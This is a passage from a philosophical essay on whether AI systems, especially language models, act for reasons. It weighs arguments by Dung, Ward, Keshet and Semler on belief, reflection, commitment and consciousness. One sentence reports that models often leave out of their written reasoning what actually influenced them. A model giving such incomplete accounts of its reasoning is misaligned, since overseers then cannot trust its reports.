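In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. Dung gives agency five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He places this kind of control under goal-directedness. Intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons, requires more. His best argument concerns whose reasons they are. When you reach for a cup, your brain represents the movements involved and their outcomes, but you can neither experience these representations nor reflect on them. If calculating outcomes were enough, these calculations would also count as acting for a reason.

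A defender of Butlin can say that your motor system only computes how to move your arm, while the robot's calculations determine what the whole robot does. Burge similarly requires an organism's action to come from the whole organism. This answer seems fair, but Dung can still object that you have a point of view from which the cup is worth reaching for, while it isn't obvious that a robot has anything beyond its calculations that the reasons could belong to.

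Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them as a result. He follows Newen and Starzak in setting three requirements for belief. The system's information must be separate enough from its motivation to combine with different desires. The information must have some structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties. And the system must revise the information in response to new evidence. Adams and Dickinson's rats show some sign of meeting the first requirement, since the same information, that pressing brought pellets, led them to press when they wanted the pellets and to press less when they didn't. Dung thinks some model-based systems might meet all three requirements, now or soon.

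Dung presents beliefs and reflection as jointly sufficient for a system to own its reasons, and leaves open whether a system could own them in some simpler way. If reflection isn't necessary, Butlin's systems might act for reasons, and Dung's proposal doesn't rule this out. Dung and Butlin agree about what model-based systems do, but disagree about whether a reason can be a system's own without a capacity like reflection. The example of the toddler running in from the rain suggests that sometimes it can.

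### Language models

Language models are in nearly the opposite position to an animal such as a cat, which may respond to the right facts but can't cite them. A model can cite considerations for and against almost anything, but it is hard to show that those considerations affect what it does.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, holds that a system is an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly across a wide range of environments to achieve coherent goals. He notes that language models may instead adapt to spurious features of a prompt. Sclar and colleagues, whom he cites, changed only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, a fairly small model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points. An extra space is not a reason to change an answer, so a model that changes its answer because of one isn't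 responding to a reason.

This is a good objection to the claim that such a model has coherent goals, though later and larger models may be more consistent. But someone can respond to irrelevant things and still respond to reasons. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right would surely have rejected a pair with a hole in it. To test whether a model responds to reasons, we have to change the relevant facts too, as Jia did. Ward himself finds the evidence on current models inconclusive.

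Ward also differs from Korsgaard on the role of reflection. He treats the ability to evaluate and change one's own goals as a condition of being a *person*, separate from the condition of being an agent. On his account, a system could therefore be an agent without considering whether its goals were good. In 2025, he knew of no study that had tested AI systems for this ability.

We can also apply Schlosser's conditions to a language model. It will readily offer considerations to justify what it recommends. Some evidence suggests that models can also be aware of what they are disposed to do. Ward describes a study in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. The models could then describe themselves as risk-taking, although nothing in the training data had described the behaviour. But a model can know its general tendencies without knowing what moved it in a particular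 case, and models often leave what influenced them out of their written reasoning. Schlosser also requires that a consideration move the model because the model is ready to cite it, and none of this evidence shows that.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that reasons guide what language models write. A model calculates the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, and a procedure then picks one of the likely ones. Keshet argues that this picking isn't a choice, even when it is random, and thinks the same is true of models that reason step by step. Such a model may write several explanations and select the one that comes up most often, but it doesn't weigh them as competing reasons or endorse the one it selects.

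He says his argument is compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's view that control consists in responsiveness to reasons. He argues that models fail even this test because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern their behaviour. But a system could respond to reasons *by means of* statistical correlations it has learned. A full description of the activity in Leila's brain wouldn't mention reasons either. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, responsiveness depends on what a system would do if the reasons were different, and we don't learn that from a description of how it picks words. When GPT-4 told a man to call for help, and stopped once he said an ambulance was on its way, its answer depended on a fact that mattered.

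Keshet's stronger premise is that a model's words mean nothing to the model. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty but not mistaken, because the number has meaning only for the people who read it. If a model's states are like this, then no consideration can be *its* reason. Keshet supports the premise by arguing that models trained on text learn how words relate to each other but not how they relate to things. This is hard to assess without an account of what makes a state meaningful for the system that has it. Perhaps a state gets its meaning partly from how it guides the system's behaviour, in which case we would have to look at what the model does with it. Keshet answers that behaving just like something with meaningful states isn't proof of having them, which is right but doesn't prove that models lack them.

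Keshet's other main premise is that models lack commitments. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another defend breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. A person who did this would owe us an explanation. Keshet also claims that models can't reconcile the two statements, which is less clear, because one can show a model both and ask it to. More importantly, he introduces commitment as a requirement for moral responsibility. Cats make no commitments, so if they act for reasons, a lack of commitments can't show that models don't.

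### Reasons without feeling

If understanding a reason as a reason required consciousness, we might be able to settle the question for many machines at once. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it doesn't. She imagines building a robot with every sophisticated capacity we like except consciousness, so that there is nothing it is like to be the robot. Then she asks whether it could respond to moral reasons, which on her account involves three abilities:

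- It must notice morally relevant facts, for example that one way home would injure a bystander.
- It must recognise such a fact as a reason, and so count it against going that way.
- It must be able to change its decision accordingly, and decide differently when the reasons differ.

Semler argues that recognising a fact as a reason does not require feeling. We often learn that someone is in pain by seeing or hearing them, but we can also learn it from a third person's report. For Semler, it matters whether an agent gets the information, not how. A robot recognises a fact as a reason if the fact counts as a reason when the robot evaluates its options.

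The demanding view may therefore require little. Korsgaard and Schlosser both require agents to take considerations *as* reasons, but if Semler is right, whether an agent does so depends on how information functions in its decisions. Butlin's model-based systems already come close to meeting her standard with non-moral facts. Anyone who thinks her standard is too easy to meet would have to say what else a system must do with a fact, such as compare it with other facts or explain it to someone who disagrees.

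Carissa Véliz objects that moral agents have to "feel the pull" of reasons. Semler answers that feelings guide human decisions but can also mislead us. If we found out that a woman had made a long series of flexible and apparently sensible moral decisions without any feelings influencing them, Semler argues, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. This seems right, though we may think so partly because we know the woman has felt things on other occasions, while Semler's robot has never felt anything.

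Smithies and Weiss have a better objection. They think that a desire gives someone a reason only if it involves a feeling of attraction. Semler describes her robot as wanting to do what is right, but by wanting she means a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Her example is a teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard and feels nothing in particular about it. The teacher wants the marker only as a means, but Semler says that the desire behind it, to share her knowledge, needn't involve a feeling either. Smithies and Weiss would reject this last claim.

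If they are right, the robot has no more reason to help people than Radio Man has to turn on radios. But the robot could still be an agent, as Radio Man is.
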